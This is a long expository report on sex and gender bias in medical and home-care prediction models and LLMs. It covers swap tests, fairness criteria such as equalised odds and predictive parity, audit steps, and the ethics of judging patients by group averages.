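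The differences within single specialties are too small to interpret. In cardiology, Llama classified the patient's sex as relevant in 30.8% of cases in the role of a male doctor and 23.1% in the role of a female doctor, which fits 4 and 3 cases out of 13. Some answers were also contradictory, since GPT-4.1, in the role of a doctor of unstated sex, classified the patient's sex as necessary for the diagnosis in 40% of infectious disease cases but relevant in only 20%. Hospitals should probably not rely on a model's answers about whether it used the patient's sex, and a swap test is a better check.

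### Who the models expect to do the caring

Language models learn from text that describes families in which women do most of the caring, so their answers could contain assumptions about who provides care, as the Dutch care register did. Two experiments on parents are relevant to this possibility.

In *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, Xiu, Sun and Zhang (2025) used 69 statements about looking after a baby, covering topics such as feeding, sleep and safety. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 rated the carer's responsibility for what each described from 0 to 100. The prompts described the carer as a mother, a father or a parent. Half asked how responsible the carer should be, and half asked how responsible the carer actually is.

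The average rating of responsibility for the baby, out of 100, was 92.1 for mothers, 90.8 for parents of unstated sex and 88.7 for fathers. The 3.4-point gap between mothers and fathers is statistically clear and was about the same for both models, but it is small, and the models still rated fathers as almost fully responsible. Most of the gap came from lower ratings for fathers, since the difference between mothers and parents of unstated sex could be chance.

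The gap between the models' ratings of mothers and fathers did not depend on whether the question was about what parents do or what they ought to do. If the models had only been reflecting that mothers do more, the gap should have been smaller for the second question. The same models averaged 6.73 out of 7 on a gender equality questionnaire, which is strongly egalitarian, but these scores did not predict their ratings of mothers and fathers. A developer who only tests a model with such a questionnaire will therefore learn little about the advice it gives.

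In the second experiment, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026, *Gender Bias in LLMs*) described a Czech couple's divorce to four models and asked them to decide how the parents should divide their time with the children. In each run, one parent had a problem, such as depression, heavy drinking or having moved the children to another city without consent. The facts were the same whether the couple were called Adam and Eve or Parent 1 and Parent 2. The table shows the average share of time the models gave the parent with the problem.

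| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 49% | 32% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 41% | 39% | 42% |

Every model gave Eve more time than Adam, but this is not a pure swap test, because Eve had also taken parental leave and earned less. The same was true of Parent 2, so the gap between Parent 1 and Parent 2 helps to separate the effect of the names from that of the circumstances. Llama favoured Eve over Adam and Parent 2 over Parent 1 by the same 3 points, so the names added nothing. They added about 5 points for GPT and Gemini, and about 15 for Claude.

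Claude's figure should be treated with caution. When the problem was that the parent had repeatedly harmed the children, Claude gave Eve an average of 67% of the time with the children, compared with 8% for Adam and 3% for either parent under neutral labels. It is hard to believe that this reflects any model's actual judgement. The answers also varied enormously from run to run, possibly because the software sometimes recorded Adam's share as Eve's. The researchers call their results preliminary and did no significance tests.

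Even a real difference would not show that the model was wrong about Czech courts, which gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024. A father who asks a chatbot about his chances may get a discouraging but realistic answer. If he decides not to ask for shared care because of it, his case will add to the same statistics.

Neither experiment is about looking after a sick or elderly relative. *RubRIX* (2026), a checklist for judging AI answers to people who care for someone with dementia, includes an item for answers that assume carers are women or tell someone what she should do "as a wife/daughter". This helps a reviewer spot the assumption in a single answer, but a swap test could measure how much it affects a model's recommendations. A researcher could describe an 80-year-old who needs help with washing and lives with a healthy 75-year-old spouse, make the patient the husband in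 one version and the wife in the other, and count how often a model recommends a paid care worker. If it did so more often for the wife, it would be repeating the pattern in the Dutch records.

### How people compare

Doctors also treat women and men differently, so a model that does the same may be no worse than the people it assists. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (O’Malley, 2026) reviewed 41 papers published between 2018 and 2023 that compared the care given to male and female patients. Thirty-eight analysed past records of a group of patients, and 33 of those found a significant difference in treatment. Of the 29 that adjusted for several other factors at once, 25 still found one.

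These counts show that differences are common, but not how large they are or how many were mistakes. Some may be appropriate, because women and men with the same diagnosis can need different treatment. Journals are also more likely to publish a study that finds a difference. The same caution applies to *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), which found that 15 of 16 studies reported gender bias. That is about the same proportion as for doctors, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect either.

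The best-known human example is heart attacks. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalised with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die there as men of the same age. The difference shrank with age and was no longer significant after 74. Wong's headache patients show a similar pattern, with a large gap among the young and none among the old. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since deaths depend on the disease and how soon a patient comes to hospital, as well as on what doctors do.

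Studies of doctors are hard to compare with swap tests of models. The studies follow real patients, who differ in many ways that records do not capture, whereas a swap test compares two versions of a patient that differ only in sex. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give doctors the same written cases as the models. A doctor who saw both versions of a case would notice the change, so each doctor could see only one, and the test would need many doctors.

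## Which fairness criteria are used in audits, and how can a biased model pass them?

A swap test shows whether a patient's sex changes a model's answer, but not whether either answer is right. An auditor who also knows what happened to the patients can compare the model's mistakes about women with its mistakes about men. Fairness criteria are rules for that comparison, each requiring a particular quantity to be the same for both groups. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 such measures, only 19 of them designed for health care. Most audits use a few basic criteria or variations on them.

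### Six criteria and what each protects

In the formulas below, A is the patient's group (m for men, w for women), Y is 1 if the patient has the outcome, S is the risk the model estimates and Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the patient. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m) is the probability that the model flags a patient, given that the patient is a man.

**Demographic parity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w)

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of men and women. This protects a group that the model might otherwise flag too rarely, and it can be checked even if the recorded outcomes are wrong.

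**Equal opportunity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = w)

Equal sensitivity requires that a model be as likely to identify women who have the outcome as men who have it. The Kaiser Permanente HIV model failed this criterion because it identified 46% of men's infections and none of women's.

**Equalised odds:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = w), for y = 0 and y = 1

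Equalised odds requires a model to have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in each group. The equal false positive rate protects people without the outcome, who might otherwise get more needless tests or treatment because of their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, with equal opportunity as a looser version.

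**Calibration within groups:** P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = m) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = w) = s

If a model is calibrated for each sex, about 20 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women with an estimated risk of 20% will have the predicted outcome. This protects patients whose doctors use the number itself, for example to weigh the risk against a drug's side effects.

**Predictive parity:** P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = m) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = w)

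Equal positive predictive value means that a flag is equally reliable for both groups. A well-calibrated model can still fail this criterion. If every flagged man has a risk of 60%, while half the flagged women have a risk of 60% and half a risk of 80%, the positive predictive value is 60% for men and 70% for women.

**Counterfactual fairness:** P(Ŷ if A were w = 1 | X = x, A = m) = P(Ŷ if A were m = 1 | X = x, A = m)

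Here X is everything else the model knows about the patient. The criterion requires that the model would have treated this man the same way if he had been a woman. A swap test is a rough version of this that changes only one word. A true counterfactual would also change whatever followed from being a man, such as his height, his job and perhaps whether he learned to cook. Nobody can observe that, so an auditor has to assume a causal model, an account of what sex affects and how.

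A model can look bad for women on one criterion and good on another. In *Predicting Australian Adults at High Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Mortality*, the Framingham score, a long-established formula for heart risk, flagged 333 of the 501 men who died of cardiovascular disease (66%) but only 75 of the 481 women (16%). Yet its positive predictive value was 15.7% for women and 8.0% for men, so an auditor who checked only that measure would think the score worked better for women. Both results could occur if women in effect had to be at higher risk than men to be flagged. The figures imply that the score flagged about 480 women and 4,200 men.

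### A model that copies the record

In an invented example, a home care service has records on 1,000 men who live with their wives and 1,000 women who live with their husbands. In each group, 300 people need paid help. Past assessors gave it to 150 of those men and 270 of those women, and to nobody who didn't need it. A model trained on these records predicts perfectly who received paid help.

An auditor who has only the records will compare the model's flags with the assessors' decisions. Comparing the flags with each person's true need, if it were known, would give different results.

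| | Men, against the record | Women, against the record | Men, against need | Women, against need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 15% | 27% | 15% | 27% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of unflagged people with the outcome | 0% | 0% | 17.6% | 4.1% |

The model passes equal opportunity, equalised odds, calibration and predictive parity when it is tested against the record. When it is tested against true need, it misses half of the men who need help and a tenth of the women, but it still passes predictive parity. This is because everyone it flags does need help, and predictive parity is calculated only from the people flagged, so it does not count those the model missed.

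Matos and colleagues call fairness measures that use the recorded outcome "bias-preserving", because a model can satisfy them by repeating past decisions. They found 63 measures, and 48 are bias-preserving. They think these measures are justified when the recorded outcome is trustworthy, as with a biopsy for prostate cancer. When the outcome may reflect unequal access to care, they recommend measures that ignore it.

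In the home care example, the model fails demographic parity because it flags 15% of men and 27% of women. This failure indicates bias only because men and women have the same need. If the 150 men and 270 women it flagged had been the only people who needed help, the model would have been right about everybody and would still have failed. A service can also satisfy demographic parity without helping many more of the men who need it. To flag 27% of men, it could pick another 120 at random from the 850 the model passed over, but only about 21 of them would need help. Hardt and colleagues make both objections.

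Demographic parity can make a tool appear to favour the group it is biased against. In the study of the American tool that predicted medical costs, Black patients were about 12% of the patients and 17.7% of those whom the tool selected automatically, so comparing these rates would have suggested that it favoured them. Matos and colleagues suggest that a measure which ignores the label might have revealed the tool's racial bias, but the bias appears only when equally sick patients are compared. Conditional demographic parity makes this kind of comparison, using the share flagged among people who are alike on a legitimate factor, such as the number of chronic illnesses. For home care, the factor could be the number of daily tasks a person cannot do, if it was measured in the same way for men and women.

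### The wives are not in the data

The model leaves 150 men and 30 women without the paid help they need. If each of these people needs 14 hours of help a week and gets it from their spouse, wives do 2,100 hours of unpaid work a week and husbands do 420.

The dataset has one row per patient, so the wives are not in it. A comparison of patients shows men as the disadvantaged group. If the wives care for their husbands well, the men may be as healthy as the women who have paid help, and an audit of patients' health would find nothing wrong. A wife may give up paid work or injure her back lifting her husband. If she sees a doctor about her back, nothing in her record connects the injury to her husband's score.

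Comparing patient groups cannot show this loss under any fairness criterion, so the auditor would need data on the carers. A service could ask who else helps each patient, for how many hours, and how this affects the helper's health. The survey of carers at the American Parkinson's clinics measured strain, which is evidence that such data can be collected. The service could then compare wives with husbands. In the example, half of the wives of men who need help are left to provide it, compared with a tenth of the husbands of women who need it. Some spouses would choose to do the caring themselves, so the survey should also ask whether they were offered help and turned it down.

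The definition of need can also hide the care that wives give. If a nurse counts only the tasks that nobody is helping with, a man whose wife does everything for him appears to have no need. The 150 missed men would then drop off the list of people who need help, and the model would pass every criterion based on outcomes. To find these men, a nurse has to record what each patient cannot do before asking who lives in the house.

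### Why a model cannot pass everything

Even when the outcome is measured correctly, a model may be unable to satisfy all the criteria. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that predictive parity conflicts with equalised odds whenever the outcome is more common in one group than the other.

The proof needs only the definitions. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of people the model flags correctly is TPR × p × N, where TPR (the true positive rate) is another name for sensitivity. The number it flags wrongly is FPR × (1 − p) × N, where FPR is the false positive rate. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the correct flags divided by all flags, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore

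FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and sensitivity is 0.75 in both groups, and the base rates are 0.4 and 0.2. For 1,000 people in each group:

| | Base rate 40% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
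| People with the outcome | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 100 |
| People without the outcome | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 12.5% |

People without the outcome are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm if they belong to the group where the outcome is more common. To bring that group's false positive rate down to 12.5% while keeping the same predictive value, the model could find only about 113 of its 400 cases instead of 300. If it still found 300 at that false positive rate, its predictive value for that group would rise to 80%, and a flagged person's chance of having the outcome would then differ between the two groups.

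Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high score. The maker of COMPAS replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, an imperfect score could not have satisfied both sides.

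In courts, a false positive can mean a longer sentence, so a higher false positive rate in one group matters a great deal. In home care, a false positive means a nurse visits someone who is coping, and a missed case is much worse. That is a reason to put equal opportunity first there and let false positive rates differ between groups. For a risky drug, the false positive rate and calibration would matter more.

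The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model is perfect, so a biased label can hide it. The home care model predicts the record perfectly, so it has no false positives and satisfies both criteria, although the recorded base rates are 15% and 27%. Chouldechova raises a similar concern about her own data, because the police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders in one group more often, an audit that relies on their records may be misleading.

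### Which routes from sex to an outcome may count?

Path-specific fairness tries to separate acceptable effects of sex from unacceptable ones. Sex can influence an outcome by several routes. It affects muscle mass, which affects creatinine, the blood test in the liver score. It also affects what an assessor expects a spouse to do, and so who gets paid care. A model satisfies path-specific fairness if its prediction would stay the same when a patient's sex changed only along the unacceptable routes. In the notation above, the set of those routes is written π:

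P(Ŷ if A were w along π = 1 | X = x, A = m) = P(Ŷ if A were m = 1 | X = x, A = m)

In another invented town, a model estimates that 30% of women and 18% of men will need paid help. Four points of the 12-point gap exist because women there have more severe arthritis, and the other eight because assessors expected wives to care for their husbands. Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness both require the gap to be zero, so the model would have to ignore the difference in arthritis. Path-specific fairness allows the four points due to arthritis but requires the other eight to be removed.

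People disagree about where to draw the line, partly because many routes are mixed. Arthritis of the hands may come from hormones or from decades of cleaning work. The wife's help is also disputed. If she does wash and dress her husband, he needs less paid help, and a service with a small budget has a reason to consider this. Others could object that this treats her unpaid work as public property, and that the service would not expect as much of a husband. Both sides may agree on the figures and still disagree about what the service owes the wife.

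Data on outcomes cannot show which causal routes are operating. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary worlds. In one, a person's group directly affects whether they repay a loan, and the best credit score uses the group itself. In the other, group affects only income, income affects repayment, and the best score uses income alone. Only the first score looks obviously discriminatory, but the numbers are chosen so that group, score and repayment are statistically related in exactly the same way in both worlds. The two scores must therefore both pass or both fail any criterion that uses only these three quantities, which includes all the criteria above except the counterfactual and path-specific ones.

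An auditor of home care, like a reader of the Dutch care register, therefore needs other evidence, such as the rule the assessors followed, interviews with them, or a fresh assessment of some patients. Auditors who assume different causal routes can also reach different conclusions from the same data, so each should publish their causal model.

### How often do developers check?

Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on models of heart disease and 22 on models of COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness criterion. The papers fairly often compared the area under the curve between groups, but rarely discussed what a difference meant for fairness. Eight used separate models for women and men. Rountree and colleagues had expected the COVID-19 papers to be better, because researchers had published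 many fairness measures by then, but they were no better. The search dates from November 2023, so newer papers may differ.

The record is not much better for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints and is about three times as common in women as in men. *Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research* (Talwar, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers on models for the disease, in which women made up 74% of participants on average. Forty-two papers did not mention possible sex bias, three reported results separately by sex, and none tried to reduce bias. The review had already excluded 40 papers that did not give the numbers of women and men. Men are the minority in these studies, so a model may be less accurate for them without anybody noticing.

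Part of the problem may be that developers do not know which measure to use. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats the choice as a policy matter, since the trade-offs in intensive care differ from those in screening. Matos and colleagues recommend comparing the area under the curve between groups, together with a calibration plot for each. They advise against reporting equalised odds as a single number, because it mixes missed cases with false alarms. They also complain that papers rarely give confidence intervals for fairness measures, even though some groups are very small.

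Only one of the 63 measures concerns whether using the model does any good. It is net benefit, calculated separately for each group:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × w

Here w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of finding a case. If a service would accept four needless visits to find one person who needs help, w is 0.25. With the figures in the table above, net benefit per 1,000 people is 300 − 200 × 0.25 = 250 in the group with a base rate of 40%, and 150 − 100 × 0.25 = 125 in the other group.

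The model's net benefit is 250 in the group with the higher base rate and 125 in the other. Visiting everybody in the first group would also score 400 − 600 × 0.25 = 250, so the model adds nothing there. In the other group, visiting everybody would score zero, so the whole 125 is due to the model. An auditor should therefore compare each group's net benefit with what the service could achieve without the model, as well as comparing the groups with each other.

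### Attempts to repair a model

Developers can try to repair a model by changing the data before training, the training itself or the threshold afterwards. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) tried the first two in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*. They first looked at 60 papers on models for heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly, and only three had pointed out sex differences in accuracy. They then rebuilt published models on two public datasets. One covers 299 patients with heart failure, 105 of them women, and the models predict whether the patient died. The other covers coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart.

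The table shows the share of patients with the outcome whom the models missed, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. To balance the sexes, the team added synthetic records of women, made by interpolating between real ones.

| Training data | Heart failure, women | Heart failure, men | Coronary disease, women | Coronary disease, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mostly men | 36% | 28% | 25% | 13% |
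| Balanced | 85% | 67% | 5% | 12% |
| Women only | 74% | 67% | 4% | 23% |
| Men only | 79% | 65% | 22% | 12% |

With the original data, the models missed more women than men in both diseases. In coronary disease, balancing the data nearly eliminated missed cases among women and slightly improved results for men. In heart failure, balancing made the model much worse for both sexes. The model missed 85% of the women who died, but its overall accuracy was still 76% because most patients survived and it mostly predicted survival.

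The heart failure results are uncertain. Only 34 women in that dataset died, so each test set contained about ten of these deaths, and missing one more changes the share missed by about ten percentage points. The 100 runs reuse the same 299 patients, so averaging over them does not make up for the small number of women. The improvement in coronary disease may also be overstated because, as Straw and colleagues say, artificial patients add no new information.

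Straw and colleagues also trained the model against a second program that tries to detect the patient's sex from the model's predictions, penalising the model when the program succeeds. In coronary disease, this cut the gap in missed cases between women and men from 28 points to 19 and reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 82.9%. In heart failure, it cut the gap from 21 points to 20. They point out that the disease may be harder to predict in one sex from the available tests, in which case no adjustment to the training would close the gap.

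The simplest repair is to change the threshold after training. Hardt and colleagues show how to choose a separate threshold for each group so that sensitivity is equal, a criterion called equal opportunity, using only the scores, groups and outcomes. Equalised odds is harder to achieve because it may require some decisions to be made at random, and it limits accuracy for everybody to that of the group that is hardest to predict. In their test on 301,536 credit scores, a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalised odds.

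In medicine, making predictions worse for men does not help any woman. Matos and colleagues therefore suggest a minimum standard that the model must meet for every group, instead of requiring equality even when it makes predictions worse for some. None of these repairs would help in the home care example if the developer measured success against the record, because the model's sensitivity would already be 100% for both sexes.

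### Ranking women against men

Some services rank patients and help those at the top of the list. In that case a woman competes with men as well as with other women. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, devised a measure for this. The usual concordance is the probability that, of two patients, the one who falls ill first has the higher score. Their version, xCI, fixes the group of each patient:

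xCI(a, b) = P(R₁ > R₂ | T₁ < T₂, patient 1 in group a, patient 2 in group b)

R is the patient's score and T is the time until they fall ill. xCI(men, women) covers pairs in which the man falls ill first, and xCI(women, men) covers pairs in which the woman does.

They tested it on PREVENT, the American Heart Association's separate equations for women and men, which estimate the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure. They used the records of about 20,000 American patients.

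| Pairs compared | PREVENT ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Two men | 0.745 |
| Two women | 0.825 |
| Man falls ill before woman | 0.815 |
| Woman falls ill before man | 0.755 |

PREVENT performs better among women than among men. But when a woman and a man compete for the same place, it ranks the right person first in about 6 more pairs out of 100 when that person is the man than when it is the woman. Wang and colleagues do not consider this disparity substantial, and they give no confidence intervals for it.

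Even a good score will usually show some gap of this kind. If men have more heart disease, an accurate model gives them higher scores on average, so it will more often misrank pairs in which the woman falls ill first. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, raising one group's scores improves the ranking in one direction and worsens it in the other. The measure shows who gains from a ranking, but a gap does not prove that the scores are wrong. The gap also matters less when there is enough help for everybody who needs it.

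The team found a much larger gap in a model that predicts death among 7,874 people aged 50 or over in Minnesota. When comparing a man and a woman, the model ranked their risk correctly in 80% of cases where the man died first, but in only 43% where the woman did, which is worse than chance. Removing sex as a predictor nearly closed the gap, with figures of 64% and 63%. The team then altered two blood measurements for every woman so that they carried information about sex, and the gap in the model without sex widened to 77% and 46%.

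Removing sex from a model's inputs can also directly widen a gap between the sexes. Matos and colleagues describe a model, built from the records of nearly 40,000 glaucoma patients, that predicts who will need eye surgery. They report that the shares of men and women it flagged differed by 0.134 without the sensitive attributes and by 0.038 with them.

### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that authors should report about a prediction model. Several concern fairness. Authors should describe known health inequalities between groups, explain any steps taken to make the model fair, and give its performance, with confidence intervals, for important subgroups. They should also explain why they chose the outcome and whether they assessed it in the same way across social groups. The developer of the home care model would have to explain this too, and an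 honest explanation would reveal the problem.

People use PROBAST+AI (2025) to assess models that others have built. They examine the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, and judge how likely each is to make the results misleading. The original PROBAST (2019) already included checks on whether researchers determined the outcome in a similar way for everyone and without knowing the predictors. The home care record fails the second check because the assessors knew who had a wife.

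Neither document sets a pass mark, tells developers which fairness criterion to use, or requires them to collect data on unpaid carers. Matos and colleagues think reporting guidelines treat fairness cautiously and without much detail because the research on fairness measures is still unclear. Authors can also complete a checklist without doing a good audit.

### Steps of a sound audit

1. Write down what happens to a person whom the model flags, and to one it passes over. List everybody affected, including relatives who will do the work if the service does not.

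2. Choose the main criterion before looking at the results, and give the reason. If the model offers help, start with sensitivity. If it leads to a risky treatment, start with false positives and calibration.

3. Check the label on a random sample of patients, including some the model did not flag. In the home care example, a nurse who visited 100 unflagged men and 100 unflagged women would expect to find about 18 men and 4 women who need paid help. A difference that large would rarely be due to chance, so 200 visits could uncover a bias that 2,000 records hide.

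4. Report the number of people behind every figure, with confidence intervals, for women and men and for combinations such as women over 80 who live alone. Then search for groups that nobody thought of. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, describe a program that repeatedly splits patients into subgroups wherever the gap between predicted and actual risk differs most. On data from a large heart attack trial, it found that the accuracy of six models varied with age, sex, blood pressure and signs of heart failure.

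5. Allow for treatment that patients received because of the score. Suppose 100 flagged women have a true risk of 30%, and a treatment halves it. Only 15 of them fall ill, and the model seems to have doubled their risk. If doctors treat flagged men less often, the same model will look well calibrated for men. Neher and Wolfson deal with this by estimating what would have happened without treatment.

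6. Ask the carers how many hours they give, what it costs them and whether anybody offered them help. Compare women with men among the carers as well as among the patients.

7. If a repair seems necessary, test it on new patients and check that no group is worse off than before. Repeat the audit while the model is in use. Matos and colleagues cite a model for pneumonia after surgery, in American hospitals for veterans, whose accuracy fell more for Black patients than for white ones over ten years.

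## When is it fair to judge a patient by the average of a group?

An audit can show that a model makes more mistakes about women than about men, but not whether a service should have taken sex or marriage into account. That question arises even when the group average is correct. Suppose a man of 80 needs two hours of help a day and lives with his wife, who is 75 and in good health. Most wives in her position do help. May the service give him fewer paid hours on that basis?

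### What a group average can do for a patient

A doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure, but she can only estimate the risk of a heart attack from how often similar people have had one. That estimate may be worse if the comparison ignores sex or race. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) argue that when race predicts an outcome and a model omits it, decisions get worse for every group, and often most for minorities, because the model mostly reflects the majority. They write mainly about race but think the discussion may extend to sex. The score used for patients waiting for a liver similarly disadvantaged women until its developers gave them extra points.

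A group attribute can also make up for poor records. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, followed 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black, to see who developed bowel cancer within ten years. Black participants had higher rates of the cancer, but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4% of white participants) and more did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but made no difference for Black participants, probably in part because many of their relatives' cancers were missing from the answers.

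A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race and letting the weight on family history differ by race raised Black participants' share of the half with the highest estimated risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The area under the curve for Black participants barely changed (0.608 to 0.611), so the main gain was in who would be prioritized for screening.

The same method could help women whose sexual history doctors seldom record. In the invented clinic, doctors asked only 30 of the 100 women who had a new partner about it, and 1.6% of the women with a "no" or a blank were infected. If the men had the same numbers of new partners and infections but doctors asked all of them, 1% of the men with a "no" would be infected. A model that ignores sex would estimate a risk of about 1.3% for both groups. Adding sex raises the women's estimate to 1.6%, which is right on average but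 too low for the 70 women with a new partner whom nobody asked, whose risk is 10%.

Zink and colleagues warn that adjustment may not help if the label is biased. Home care records may understate the needs of men with wives, and a model that adds sex would then reproduce that understatement more closely.

### Guiding a choice and sharing out a supply

Whether a patient should welcome a more accurate estimate depends on how it will be used. A woman deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, gains nothing from a score that is too high or too low, and her doctor also wants an accurate one. Paulus and Kent call such predictions non-polar. A prediction is polar if everybody being scored would prefer a score at the same end. People want a high score if it brings them a donor organ, and a low one if a high score could lead to compulsory treatment or an investigation for child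 abuse.

Paulus and Kent think an unbiased model is enough for non-polar predictions, and they favour including a group attribute when it improves accuracy. In polar cases, patients have competing claims. Using race or sex to settle those claims is much like a bank using race to refuse loans, which would be wrong even if it improved the bank's predictions. Hours of paid home care are scarce, and most people who need them would like more. On this view, a service should not cut a man's hours on the grounds that wives usually cope.

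The distinction does not settle every case, because the liver score is used to ration scarce organs and still uses sex. The points it adds for women move some men down the list. The best reason to accept this is that the points correct for a blood test that reads too low for most women, which brings the score closer to the patient's own condition. Paulus and Kent allow for this, since they treat a biased model as a separate problem that adding a group attribute can often fix. Cutting a man's care hours because he has a wife does not correct any measurement of him, and it depends on a guess about what she will do.

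An adjustment can also help people in one setting and harm them in another. Doctors test lungs by comparing how much air a patient can blow out in a second with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Black Americans blow out less on average, so some formulas set a lower expected amount for them. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) recounts that in 1978 the American workplace safety regulator required such an adjustment in the cotton industry, to stop employers from turning away Black applicants. In a clinic, the same adjustment can make a sick Black patient look healthy.

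Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected amount of air is 4.0 litres for white men of a certain age and height and 3.4 litres for Black men. A Black man who blows 3.0 litres reaches 88% of the lower figure and 75% of the higher one. The first result helps him if he is applying for a job, and the second if he is ill and needs a diagnosis.

### Being treated as a type

The man of 80 could object that the service never looked at him or his wife, only at couples like them. Taken broadly, this objection rules out too much. Paulus and Kent observe that prediction and prejudice overlap because both judge people by their group, and that is as true of people with high cholesterol as of women. A service that refused to generalise could not even predict that a man who needs help with washing today will need it next week.

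It is harder to answer the narrower objection that the service relied on an average when it could easily have found out the facts about this couple. Measuring the muscle mass of everyone on a liver waiting list would be a lot of work, but an assessor needs only a minute to ask a wife whether she can lift her husband.

Risberg, Johansson and Hamberg (2009) explain in *A theoretical model for analysing gender bias in medicine* that true averages can mislead doctors too. The average difference between women and men is often smaller than the differences among women or among men. A doctor who has learned the average may apply it to every patient, which they call "knowledge-mediated gender bias". In a Swedish examination, 289 junior doctors considered a written case of irritable bowel syndrome, a common gut disorder, with a male patient in some versions and a female patient in others. The doctors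 suggested more X-rays for the man, and more tranquillisers and lifestyle advice for the woman, although Swedish doctors have no recommendation to treat the sexes differently for this condition.

According to Risberg and her colleagues, bias can come from assuming a difference that does not exist, or from assuming sameness where women and men differ in their bodies or their lives. In home care, an assessor who believes that husbands can't cook assumes a difference that may not exist in the couple in front of her. A service that deducts the same number of care hours for every married patient assumes sameness, and it will leave many women relying on husbands who are several years older and too frail to help.

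### A true average with an unjust history

Suppose wives really do more of the caring, partly for unfair reasons. Employers may have paid women less, and families may have expected daughters to give up work. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) distinguishes two ways injustice gets into data. It can make the data wrong, as when biased managers give women poor reviews for good work. It can also shape the facts that the data correctly record, in which case more accurate data will not remove the problem.

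Hellman's main example is a woman whose partner has abused her. Such a woman is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge her more. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, because the insurer makes the victim worse off and its reason for doing so is the injustice itself. She thinks the same applies when the reason is a direct effect of the injustice, such as the poor skills of a job applicant who went to an underfunded school.

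Hellman treats compounding as one reason against a decision, which other reasons can outweigh. She thinks it outweighs the insurer's reasons for charging the woman more. But an insurer that charged average prices while its competitors did not would lose customers, so she suggests a law may have to bind all insurers.

In home care, the argument is a stronger reason to protect the wife than the patient. If she is at home and used to doing the housework because of unfair expectations, a service that withholds paid hours because it assumes she will cope relies on those expectations and adds to the harm they do.

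Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, gives a strong reply. He imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide on early release from prison. Some prisoners do badly on it because they were abused as children. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks it owes these prisoners only what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as responsible for their situation and as dangerous. The state would be more open to criticism if it used the abuse itself as a predictor, because it could then seem to accept the abuse as a fact of life. Hellman answered that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

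Eidelson's own objection is that inequality does more harm over time when it follows a visible trait such as sex, because people begin to use the trait as a proxy and those who have it adapt. For example, a woman who expects to become the family's carer may choose part-time work. She then has less money to pay for help and looks like the obvious person to provide the care. This objection would apply even if a service judged every couple correctly.

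Both arguments count against presuming that a wife will cope, since the presumption is useful only because women do more of the caring. On Eidelson's view, asking her exploits nothing, because a service in a perfectly fair society would also need to know who can help. Hellman could still object to relying on a wife's "yes" if unfair expectations produced it. Eidelson would instead worry that the answers might still leave most of the work with women.

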